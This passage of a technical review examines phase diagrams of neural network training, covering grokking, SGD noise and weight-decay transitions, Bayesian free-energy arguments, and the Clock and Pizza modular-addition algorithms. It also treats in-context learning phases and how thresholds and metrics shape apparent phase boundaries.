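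There is also a gap between their account and the phase diagram of Luo and colleagues. In the linear regime, the input weights of an infinitely wide network never move appreciably, so the network would stay lazy however long it trained. Grokking must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out, such as finite width or weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes it as a fast approach to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the one with learned features. This report calls these stages of a single run. They become separate phases on a diagram only if some networks stop, or get stuck, before the drift is complete.

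### Noise and failed training

Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction differs somewhat from the one the whole training set would give. A higher learning rate amplifies these errors and a larger batch averages them out, so the learning rate divided by the batch size acts much like a temperature.

Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, used this temperature as one axis and the size of the starting weights as the other. They gave each "student" network the task of copying a "teacher" network of the same shape, with 3 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and 1 output. Only the weights between the two hidden layers were trainable. For each combination of settings they trained 100 students for 100,000 steps and found three phases:

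- At low temperature, with small starting weights, the students learned well.
- At low temperature, with large starting weights, they were jammed. Their features stayed close to where they had started.
- At high temperature, noise dominated. The students lost all trace of their starting features without learning the right ones.

The final loss is high in both failed phases, so it cannot distinguish them. Park and colleagues needed another order parameter, the correlation between a student's features at the start and end of training.

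The jammed phase comes from the shape of the activation function, tanh, which is steep around zero and almost flat for large inputs. At an input of 3, its slope is about 1% of its slope at zero, so very little of the training signal passes through. If the inputs to tanh follow a bell curve, the outputs cluster around zero as long as the input variance is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the output distribution splits into two peaks that move toward −1 and 1, where tanh is flat. This puts the boundary at a starting variance of roughly 1/2, which can be calculated before training. This boundary depends on tanh being flat at both ends, and ReLU networks are expected to behave differently.

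The boundary of the noisy phase is harder to predict. The trainable weights form a matrix, and its eigenvalues (strictly, those of the matrix times its own transpose) measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Noise pushes the eigenvalues apart while the training signal pulls them toward their targets. Their average spacing settles down only if

temperature ÷ spacing ≤ signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient

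where the gradient is the direction of change computed from the loss. The derived line follows the measured transition well, but the authors calculated the signal-to-noise ratio at the end of training. Someone planning a run would not have that number, so this boundary explains the map better than it predicts it.

A follow-up removed the problem for a simpler network. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) studied a single weight matrix learning to copy another, with unlimited data. At a step size ε, each step keeps a fraction 1 − ε of the old weights and adds a fraction ε of the target. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ε)^t of the random starting weights is left. Their threshold for the target's pattern to stand out from the remaining randomness simplifies to

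(1 − (1 − ε)^t) ÷ (1 − ε)^t > σ × r^(1/4)

where σ is the scale of the starting weights and r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. If σ and r are both 1, the learned part has to outweigh the random part. This takes 7 steps at a step size of 0.1. With σ = 4 it takes 16. The boundary therefore moves as training continues, and a network that looks disordered after one step may only need more time. Step sizes above 2 are different, because the errors then grow with every step.

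The teacher–student maps show only whether training works, because the student has one correct answer to approach and no other solution scores equally well. Park, Bocchi and colleagues find a similar arrangement of phases in nonlinear networks and on real data. This could save people time when choosing a learning rate, but it would not help them choose between two rules that both fit the data.

### Features that disappear in jumps

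The maps just described leave out weight decay. In plain SGD, weight decay has the same effect as L2 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a network on MNIST without the penalty, then raised the penalty's strength β in small steps, retraining to convergence after each one. The error rose in sudden jumps, five of them large. At each jump, the network lost the ability to recognize particular digits. Three networks that started from different solutions lost these abilities at the same values of β, and a tenfold higher learning rate made no visible difference.

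This is a change in the learned solution, and a simpler kind of network allows an exact derivation. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row and has no activation function. Suppose the data contain a feature, here an independent pattern linking inputs to outputs, of strength c, and the network has learned it with strength u. In a network with three weight matrices, the cheapest way to get a strength of u is for each matrix to contribute its cube root. The loss for this feature is then

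½ (u − c)² + (3β/2) × u^(2/3)

The squared term favors learning the feature and the penalty favors ignoring it. Close to u = 0, the penalty always rises faster than the error falls, so a network that ignores the feature sits in a dip and has to climb before it can improve. For a feature of strength 0.8, the formula gives three ranges:

| L2 strength β | Dips in the loss | Lower dip |
|---|---|---|
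| Above 0.35 | Ignored only | Ignored |
| 0.29 to 0.35 | Ignored and learned | Ignored |
| Below 0.29 | Ignored and learned | Learned |

For a feature of strength c, the learned solution disappears when β passes 3 × (c/4)^(4/3), and the two dips are equally deep at β = (c/2)^(4/3). Weak features therefore disappear before strong ones as β rises. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a network with two features. The network lost the feature of strength 0.8 at β = 0.36 and the one of strength 0.9 at β = 0.42, close to the calculated 0.35 and 0.41.

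These transitions are first-order in the physicists' sense. Where both dips exist, which one the network occupies depends on its history, so a single point on the map can need more than one label. The type of transition also depends on the number of layers. With only two weight matrices, the penalty is β × u and the learned strength is c − β, so the feature fades smoothly to nothing as β rises to c.

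This theory predicts something about the content of the learned solution, since anyone who knows the strengths of the features in the data can calculate which ones a given β rules out. But strength is a statistical property, so if an accidental pattern is stronger than the intended one, the intended one disappears first.

### Waiting for an escape

A network stuck in the higher dip is metastable, like very clean water that stays liquid below 0 °C. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that grokking is the wait before noise pushes the network out of that dip. They trained networks with a penalty strong enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty and continued training. These networks took about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data) to relearn the feature, and did so abruptly. Networks with fresh random weights learned it in about 10 epochs. Networks that had lost both features recovered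 them in two steps, which took more than 10,000 epochs.

In chemistry, the Arrhenius law gives the typical time for random jolts to carry a molecule over an energy barrier. Applied to training, it is

log of escape time = constant + barrier × batch size ÷ learning rate

up to a conversion factor for the temperature. The time is extremely sensitive to the learning rate. If the last term is 2, halving the learning rate makes it 4, and the wait becomes e², or about 7.4, times as long. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs each, and their logarithms lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.991).

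The slope of the line, however, implies a barrier of 0.15, about fifty times the 0.003 calculated for the easiest route out. The paper attributes the difference to the many other directions in which the network can move. But in the formula it uses, those directions multiply every escape time by the same factor, which would shift the line without making it steeper. The paper also gives two values for the penalty in the trapping runs, β = 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption. By the formula above, a network at 0.32 that lacks the weaker feature is already in the lower dip, so it has no lower one to escape to. The reported escapes fit the theory only if β was below about 0.29.

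These results are all for linear networks. For nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner rely on earlier evidence of similar jumps, such as the lost digits on MNIST, and did not measure escape times. A linear network also cannot memorize noisy examples the way a grokking transformer memorizes sums. In a run with only 25 training examples, the error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped, but the network had not fitted its training data perfectly before the drop and could not have done so.

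The existing measurements on modular arithmetic don't look much like Arrhenius escape either. Halving the learning rate makes grokking take about 1.4 times as long in Kataria's fitted formula, and twice as long in the theory of Pracher and colleagues. Both are power laws, so the delay grows much more slowly than the exponential in Arrhenius escape. Measuring grokking times over a wide enough range of learning rates and batch sizes, on a task where ordinary networks grok without being trapped first, should be able to settle the question. For now, the trapping experiments show one way to produce a long delay followed by a jump, but most grokking may not happen that way.

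### Fit against complexity

The last derivation leaves out the path of training altogether and compares the finished solutions. It returns to the idealized Bayesian learner of Chen and colleagues, which favors the region of weights with the lowest free energy. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe derived the formula, which is approximate:

F = n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss of the best solution in the region, and λ is its LLC, the measure of complexity. The logarithm is natural.

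The n × L term arises because a solution's probability falls by a factor of e for every unit of total loss. The λ × log n term reflects how many weight settings are nearly as good as the best one. With n examples, the learner can distinguish losses that differ by roughly 1/n. By the definition of the LLC, the volume of weights within that tolerance shrinks like (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this is λ × log n. Doubling the data therefore halves the volume if λ is 1 and divides it by 1,024 if λ is 10.

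Now take a simple solution and a complex one, where the complex one has the lower loss. They swap places when their free energies are equal. The extra loss of the simple solution then exactly balances the extra complexity of the other:

n × (loss gap) = (LLC gap) × log n

n ÷ log n = (LLC gap) ÷ (loss gap)

Suppose the LLC gap is 100 and the loss gap is 0.01. The right-hand side is then 10,000, and the solution is n ≈ 117,000 examples.

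| Examples | Advantage of the complex solution in loss | Its cost in complexity | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 921 | Simple |
| 116,700 | 1,167 | 1,167 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,382 | Complex |

The swap is very sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 120,000 examples, that difference is only about 30, but the odds already favor the complex solution by more than ten trillion to one.

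The approximation omits terms that hardly change with n, but these matter when the dataset is small. Chen and colleagues calculated the dataset size at which the pentagon and hexagon swap in their six-feature network, where the LLC gap is 1.5 and the loss gap is about 0.021. The approximation predicts a swap at 445 examples. However, the hexagon needs larger weights, and the learner's prior mildly favored small ones. Including the prior moved the prediction to 601, and in their simulations the swap occurred between 600 and 700.

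That preference, called a prior, is the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay. In Chen and colleagues' approximation, halving the width of the prior quadruples the extra penalty on the hexagon's weights, which moves the swap to about 1,040 examples. Repeating the calculation for other widths would trace a boundary between pentagons and hexagons, with the amount of data on one axis and the strength of the preference on the other.

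Unlike the theories of noise and starting scale, this one compares specific solutions and predicts which should prevail. It requires knowing the solutions beforehand, along with their losses and LLCs, which is possible for polygons. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) also derives LLC formulas for small networks that learn modular addition and whose hidden units square their inputs. For addition modulo p, each hidden unit in use typically adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, or 79 when p = 53. The total keeps growing until it reaches about 150,000, which would take about 1,900 units. A solution that uses fewer distinct units is therefore simpler, in the sense that its LLC is lower.

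### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Applying the formula to real networks, which learn by gradient descent, is a conjecture. The n in the formula counts examples, whereas a training run usually has a fixed set of examples and a growing number of steps. Cullen and colleagues warn against equating examples with steps. They use the formula only to ask which solution is statistically preferred, not when SGD moves to it.

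Grokking shows why the distinction matters. Training loss is almost zero both before and after the jump in test accuracy, so the two solutions differ mainly in complexity. If the general solution has the lower LLC, as Cullen and colleagues argue, a Bayesian learner with the same training set would prefer it from the outset. The formula therefore doesn't explain the delay, which must come from how SGD moves through the weights, where laziness, barriers and noise matter.

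The polygons are a different case, because there SGD moved in the same direction that a Bayesian learner takes as data accumulate, so Chen and colleagues conjecture a link between jumps in SGD and Bayesian jumps. However, their results show that a Bayesian jump need not have a counterpart in SGD. The switch from pentagon to hexagon was the clearest jump in the Bayesian simulations, but they never saw SGD make it. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability between distant regions of parameter space without passing through the parameters in between, while SGD has to follow a path from one region to the other.

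One argument for a connection is that, under some conditions, SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like a random process that settles into approximately the Bayesian distribution. Settling would require enough time to cross the barriers, and a training run may be far too short if escape times are exponential. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy argument to agents, but still describes the link to SGD as conjectural.

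Even for an ideal Bayesian learner, L measures loss only on the kind of data used in training. When two solutions behave identically on such data, the loss gap is zero at every n, and more examples of the same kind only strengthen the preference for the solution with the lower LLC. If that solution is a proxy for the intended rule, the formula predicts that the learner will settle on the proxy.

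## Can networks with equal scores have learned different algorithms?

The free energy formula can favor one of two solutions with equal loss, but we can't tell from accuracy which one a network has learned. Mapping such solutions requires an order parameter that depends on how a network reaches its answers, or on what it does with inputs unlike its training data. Researchers have made such maps for modular addition and for learning from examples in a prompt.

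### Two ways to add on a circle

The networks of Nanda and colleagues added numbers by rotating around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in similar networks that also answered every sum correctly. Both methods place each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = k × 360° ÷ p. Here p is the modulus (59 in the paper's experiments) and k is a whole number called the frequency.

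The Clock adds the two angles, using the identities

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The network therefore has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that sets how much each position in the input contributes. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

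The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the center, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The line lies at half the angle of the answer, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units together produce an absolute value. The resulting score is approximately

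|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Take 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock face, with 30° per hour. The Clock adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. For the Pizza, the number 10 is at (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067). To double its angle, the network computes two new coordinates:

- |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183
- (|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|) ÷ √2 = 0.095

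The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at 27°, and the nearest hour mark is 30°, which again gives 1 o'clock.

Unlike the Clock's score, the Pizza's shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the center of the circle, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embeddings to a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of the sums correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, while a Clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

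### Mapping the two methods

Zhong and colleagues used two order parameters, one of which is gradient symmetricity. It compares how an answer's score would respond to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. A value of 1 means the responses always point in the same direction. The Pizza algorithm gives 1 because only the average of the two embeddings matters, whereas the Clock algorithm gives less because the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

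Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. It is the typical spread of scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 suggests the Pizza, whose score depends on a − b, and a value near 1 suggests the Clock. Of the two networks analyzed most closely, the one with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while the one with ordinary attention had 0.33 and 0.85.

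To see what happens between these two cases, they introduced a setting called the attention rate. At 0, every position gets the same fixed weight; at 1, the transformer's attention is unchanged; and values in between mix the two. They trained one-layer transformers with attention rates from 0 to 1 and widths from 32 to 512. The networks learned the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, and wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock. The paper's explanation is that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

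Zhong and colleagues describe the transitions as sharp in their introduction but as continuous when they discuss the results. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The "almost linear" boundary is less informative than it sounds because they drew it with logistic regression, which in its standard form always produces a straight line.

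A bigger limitation is that the map leaves out many networks. It shows only runs that reached perfect validation accuracy and whose number embeddings formed circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for future work. Perfect accuracy on this task is therefore compatible with several methods, most of which have not been identified.

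### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers dispute the division into Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

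This works because 15 is 3 × 5. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, so the networks use looser lists. Each hidden unit is active for a group of numbers that lie near each other on the circle for that unit's frequency. Different frequencies put different numbers next to each other, and the correct answer is the number that the groups have in common.

The method needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove a formula for how many random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from the others. For a modulus of 59, it implies that five frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

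The account was tested on Clock and Pizza transformers and on plain networks, all with one to four layers. Most hidden units in the first layer were well described by the sum of a simple wave in a and a simple wave in b. Replacing the units with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact. On this view, Clock and Pizza are like two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

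Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that even the implementations are nearly the same. They looked at the signals entering the hidden units of trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock network and the Pizza network, the signals for a given frequency formed the Pizza's disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance.

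A theorem in the paper explains the disc. The theorem assumes that each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. The signals must form a disc if the two waves have matching phase shifts, or a torus, which keeps the two angles separate, if the shifts are independent. Neither case produces the pure Clock, in which the units would receive a point on the circle at the angle of a + b. Hundreds of newly trained networks fitted this account, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

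They also recalculated the two order parameters, using every possible combination of inputs and answer instead of a random sample of 100. The values for networks with constant and ordinary attention overlapped, and neither measure could always distinguish the two kinds. But their statistical comparison shows a large difference in gradient symmetricity between the two groups. They also report that a few hidden units in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, as the Clock requires. The shift between the groups seems real, but the evidence fits a gradual change along one family of solutions better than it fits two separate algorithms.

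The number of phases on this map therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe the algorithms. Someone studying how the networks represent a sum may need to separate networks that someone studying the general method would group together. Every network on the map answers all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs correctly, so the distinction doesn't affect the answers of an intact network, though it could matter to someone who plans to edit or damage one.

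A researcher should therefore choose an order parameter that suits the purpose of the map. If the purpose is to predict behavior, the measure should separate solutions that behave differently on at least some inputs. The researcher should also test the measure on many networks, including those that fall between the clear examples. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks were far apart on both measures, but overlap appeared in larger samples.

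### Four algorithms for continuing a sequence

Solutions can behave differently in more ways with in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied this ability with Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own randomly drawn table of probabilities.

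A two-layer transformer learned to predict the next state in sequences generated by Markov chains. Each training sequence came from one chain, picked at random from a set of between 4 and 2,048 that was fixed before training. Four algorithms can do this task with varying success. They differ in whether they count single states (unigrams) or pairs of neighboring states (bigrams), and in whether they use the training chains.

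| Algorithm | Evidence from the prompt | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | How often each state occurs | Those frequencies |
| Bigram inference | How often each state follows the current one | Those frequencies |
| Unigram retrieval | How often each state occurs | The training chains that match best |
| Bigram retrieval | How often each state follows each other state | The training chains that match best |

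A smaller example shows how the two bigram algorithms differ. Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and two training chains. B follows A 90% of the time in one chain and 60% of the time in the other. A prompt from the 60% chain contains ten moves from A, six of them to B. Bigram inference adds one imaginary observation for each state and predicts B with probability 7/12, or 58%. Bigram retrieval gives the 60% chain 96% of the weight because that chain fits the prompt much better, and it predicts B with probability 61%.

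Suppose a prompt comes from a new chain, and only three of its ten moves from A go to B. Bigram inference predicts 4/12, or 33%. Bigram retrieval can use only the chains it has stored, so it picks the closer one and predicts 60%. A longer prompt would only increase the weight retrieval gives to the wrong chain. The two algorithms therefore differ widely on the new chain, although they almost agree on the familiar one.

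Park, Lubana and colleagues used this kind of difference to build two tests. In the first, they shuffled the states in a prompt, which preserves unigram counts but destroys information about pairs. A large change in the network's predictions shows that it relies on bigrams. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and compared its predictions with the training chains and with a fresh set of random chains. Predictions closer to the training chains suggest retrieval.

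Together the tests divide a plot of training steps against number of training chains into four phases. The network relies on retrieval when trained on few chains and on inference when trained on many, and with enough training it uses bigrams. After 839 steps, for instance, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at 64 training chains, and above that number the network handled new chains almost as well as familiar ones. Changing only the length of the prompt could also change which algorithm best described the network.

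Because training time is one of the axes, a single run can pass through several phases. With 64 chains, the network began with unigram inference and switched to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, it gradually shifted toward bigram retrieval. Its predictions on familiar chains kept improving while those on new chains got worse. Researchers call this loss of a general ability "transience", and it does not show up in the training loss.

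### A weighted mix

Near the boundaries, no single algorithm describes the network well. Park, Lubana and colleagues therefore wrote its predicted probabilities as a weighted average:

network's prediction ≈ w₁ × unigram inference + w₂ × bigram inference + w₃ × unigram retrieval + w₄ × bigram retrieval

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The fit was almost perfect in every setting they tried. They calculated the weights using only sequences from the training chains, then used them to predict the network's performance on new chains. The predictions followed the rise and fall of that performance during training, including sudden changes that barely affected the training loss.

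This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect a bad solution from ordinary data. Detection is possible because the algorithms differ slightly even on familiar chains, like the 58% and 61% in the example. But the researchers could use such small differences only because they had exact formulas for all four candidates.

Making the embeddings four times as wide moved the boundary for bigram inference to 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. Park, Lubana and colleagues suggest that larger networks memorize the training chains faster, leaving the general method less time to develop. When they cut the number of states from ten to two, retrieval became so easy that even 2,048 chains did not produce a lasting inference phase.

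Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found internal differences that match these phases. In bigram inference, the network has an induction head, a pair of attention layers that locate earlier occurrences of the current state and use what came next. In bigram retrieval, the second attention layer averages over the whole prompt to form a "task vector", which identifies the chain. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network made predictions for the inserted chain. Measures of attention patterns produced the same map as the network's predictions. The evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore much stronger here than for Clock and Pizza.

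Their experiments also help explain why the boundary between memorizing and generalizing lay near 94 chains. Slowing the growth of the induction head, without changing the data or the architecture, roughly doubled that number. Speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it tenfold. Whichever mechanism becomes useful first reduces the training signal for the other, so the boundary depends on how quickly each develops. At the boundary, networks that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, as expected near a first-order transition.

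### How many tasks does it take?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar boundary in transformers trained on a different problem, linear regression (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target equal to their weighted sum plus noise. The network had to predict the target for each new input.

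They compared the networks with two ideal methods. The first memorizes the weight lists from training and averages them, giving more influence to those that fit the prompt. The second is ridge regression, a standard method that treats every list of weights as possible but mildly favors small ones. Memorizing is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, and ridge regression is best for new tasks.

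As the number of training tasks increased, the networks' behavior changed smoothly from memorizing to ridge regression. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained each network on more examples without adding tasks. The extra examples made the network more like the memorizing method below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one. For the main network, it was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. This is a better way to locate a boundary than choosing an accuracy cut-off, because it shows which method the network moves toward with more training.

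Networks above the threshold learned the more general solution, even though memorizing would have given them a lower training loss. Tests on tasks halfway between two training tasks confirmed this. A network trained on 32 tasks did poorly on these tests, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

The threshold rose from about 16,000 tasks with eight weights to about 66,000 with 32 weights, a modest increase given how much larger the space of possible tasks becomes. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, but the networks also performed worse. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, much as extra width did for Markov chains.

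The cause of the threshold is less clear. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) mapped the change from retrieving known tasks to learning new ones in three settings, and attributed it to the amount of data per task rather than to limited model capacity. The race between mechanisms that Gibson and colleagues found also doesn't require the network to run out of capacity. However, they propose a second, higher threshold that does depend on capacity, above which a network never returns to memorizing.

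### Choosing a strategy by fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derived the shape of these maps from a trade-off between fit and complexity. They considered a memorizing strategy and a generalizing one in three settings: regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. For each combination of training steps N and number of tasks D, the theory gives the odds that a network will memorize:

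log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

The loss gap is how much better memorizing does on the training tasks. The complexity gap is how much more complicated memorizing is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each strategy needs and measured the size of the result. A memorizing program has to store every task, so its size grows with D. They raised each size to a power β before taking the difference. They found α, β and γ by fitting the formula to trained networks.

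This resembles the free energy trade-off, but here the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The factor N^(1−α) reflects this, because networks improve more slowly as training goes on. Early in training, the complexity gap dominates and the network uses the simpler, general strategy. Later, the loss gap can outweigh the complexity gap, and the network starts to memorize. The formula therefore accounts for the transience of the general strategy as well as the effect of task diversity.

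The switch to memorizing happens when the two terms are equal:

N = (complexity gap ÷ (γ × loss gap))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Suppose α is 0.5, so the exponent is 2. If adding tasks doubles the complexity gap and halves the loss gap, the ratio quadruples and the switch takes 16 times as long. If the loss gap shrinks nearly to zero, the network may not switch within any practical training time.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some combinations of N and D, then compared the theory with networks trained under those and other conditions. Across 72 maps with different widths, prompt lengths and task sizes, the theory explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. It agreed with 92% of their classifications, and the rank correlation for the urns was 0.97. β was smaller for wider networks, meaning that complexity counted less against memorizing.

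These figures show that three constants can describe a whole map once someone knows the competing strategies. But the theory needs both strategies as inputs and some trained networks to set the constants, so the figures don't show that it could forecast a map for a new task. The comparison also used sequences of the kind seen in training, and the paper lists new kinds of input as a next step.

The theory conflicts with what Raventós and colleagues found for training on many tasks. In their experiments, networks above the threshold kept moving toward ridge regression, and training the small network four times as long did not change its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even at high task diversity. If they are right, the apparent threshold moves as training gets longer. The second threshold that Gibson and colleagues proposed would limit this movement, but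 they inferred it from how quickly the delay before memorizing grew, because networks can't be trained indefinitely.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

Held-out examples from the training distribution are often too similar to the training data to distinguish these solutions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which points were connected in random 20-point networks. The transformers were almost perfect on held-out random networks, but they almost never got every connection right on networks made of two separate chains or two tightly linked groups. More layers and an extensive search over hyperparameters did not fix this. A phase diagram based on held-out accuracy would have shown these transformers as successful.

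The training data can determine which solution a network learns, even when every candidate fits the data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) explains this theoretically for simplified transformers. The network learns an induction head when the training sequences are varied enough, but if they are too uniform, it learns a shortcut that fails out of distribution. Both solutions can do well on the training sequences, so the difference appears only on sequences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

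Out-of-distribution tests can also show how hyperparameters affect which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used test inputs on which the rules Equal-Count, First-Symbol and Nested give different answers. A network that follows Equal-Count scores 0% on these inputs, and one that follows First-Symbol scores about 55%. Of 270 transformers, 66 scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers. Weight decay also changed the distribution of scores, but width had no statistically significant effect.

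Scores at either end are easy to interpret because the test was designed around known rules. A middle score is more ambiguous, since a network could also reach 55% by mixing rules or by comparing each input with examples it remembers. Telling these cases apart requires looking at which answers the network gets wrong.

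## Are the phases real, or made by thresholds, seeds and stopping times?

To draw a phase diagram, researchers reduce each training run to a label. Using different thresholds or training for longer might change that label. The label may also depend on the random seed, or on a setting that neither axis shows. Researchers can test for each of these effects, and some boundaries hold up better than others.

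### One run, two labels

Tian and colleagues drew maps with the same four phases as Liu and colleagues but used different cut-offs. Liu and colleagues classify runs by when training and validation accuracy first pass 90%, and a gap of 1,000 steps between the two divides comprehension from grokking. Tian and colleagues require 95% accuracy at the end of training. They count a run as comprehension if validation accuracy was at least 50% when training accuracy reached 95%, and as grokking if it was lower.

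The four invented runs below get different labels under the two sets of rules. In all of them, training accuracy passes 90% at step 600 and 95% at step 800, and then stays high.

| Run | Validation accuracy at step 800 | Step at which it passes 90% | Final validation accuracy | Label by Liu's rules | Label by Tian's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1,400 | 99% | Comprehension | Grokking |
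| B | 60% | 30,000 | 99% | Grokking | Comprehension |
| C | 5% | 20,000 | 93% | Grokking | Memorization |
| D | 5% | 20,000 | 40% | Grokking | Memorization |

Networks like run D appear in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, which reports on 20 networks trained for 20,000 passes through the data, with weight decays from 0.1 to 2. Four generalized and later stopped generalizing. Whether this happened depended on the random seed and showed no clear trend with weight decay. Some papers call such a collapse "anti-grokking", but Tian and colleagues use the term for networks that never generalize.

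Memorization is the least certain of the four labels, because a run may only have needed more time to generalize. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, point out that a failure to grok is hard to define formally, since training can't continue forever. They fitted a curve that predicts the generalization step from the data fraction, and gave up on a run if it had not generalized by 1,000 steps after the predicted step. This saves computing time but can mislabel slow runs, because learning rate and weight decay also affect when a run generalizes.

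Training for longer directly tests whether a boundary is only an effect of the time limit. If it is, Kataria's fitted formula implies that training ten times as long would move the boundary to a weight decay about 36 times lower. A boundary between two lasting outcomes would hardly move. Raventós and colleagues used this kind of test to locate their threshold.

### Can a sharp metric make a sharp boundary?

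A score can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

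accuracy = p⁵

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves steadily, but its accuracy curve starts almost flat and then rises steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers rose abruptly with model size, but a score based on the number of wrong characters improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the abilities labeled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

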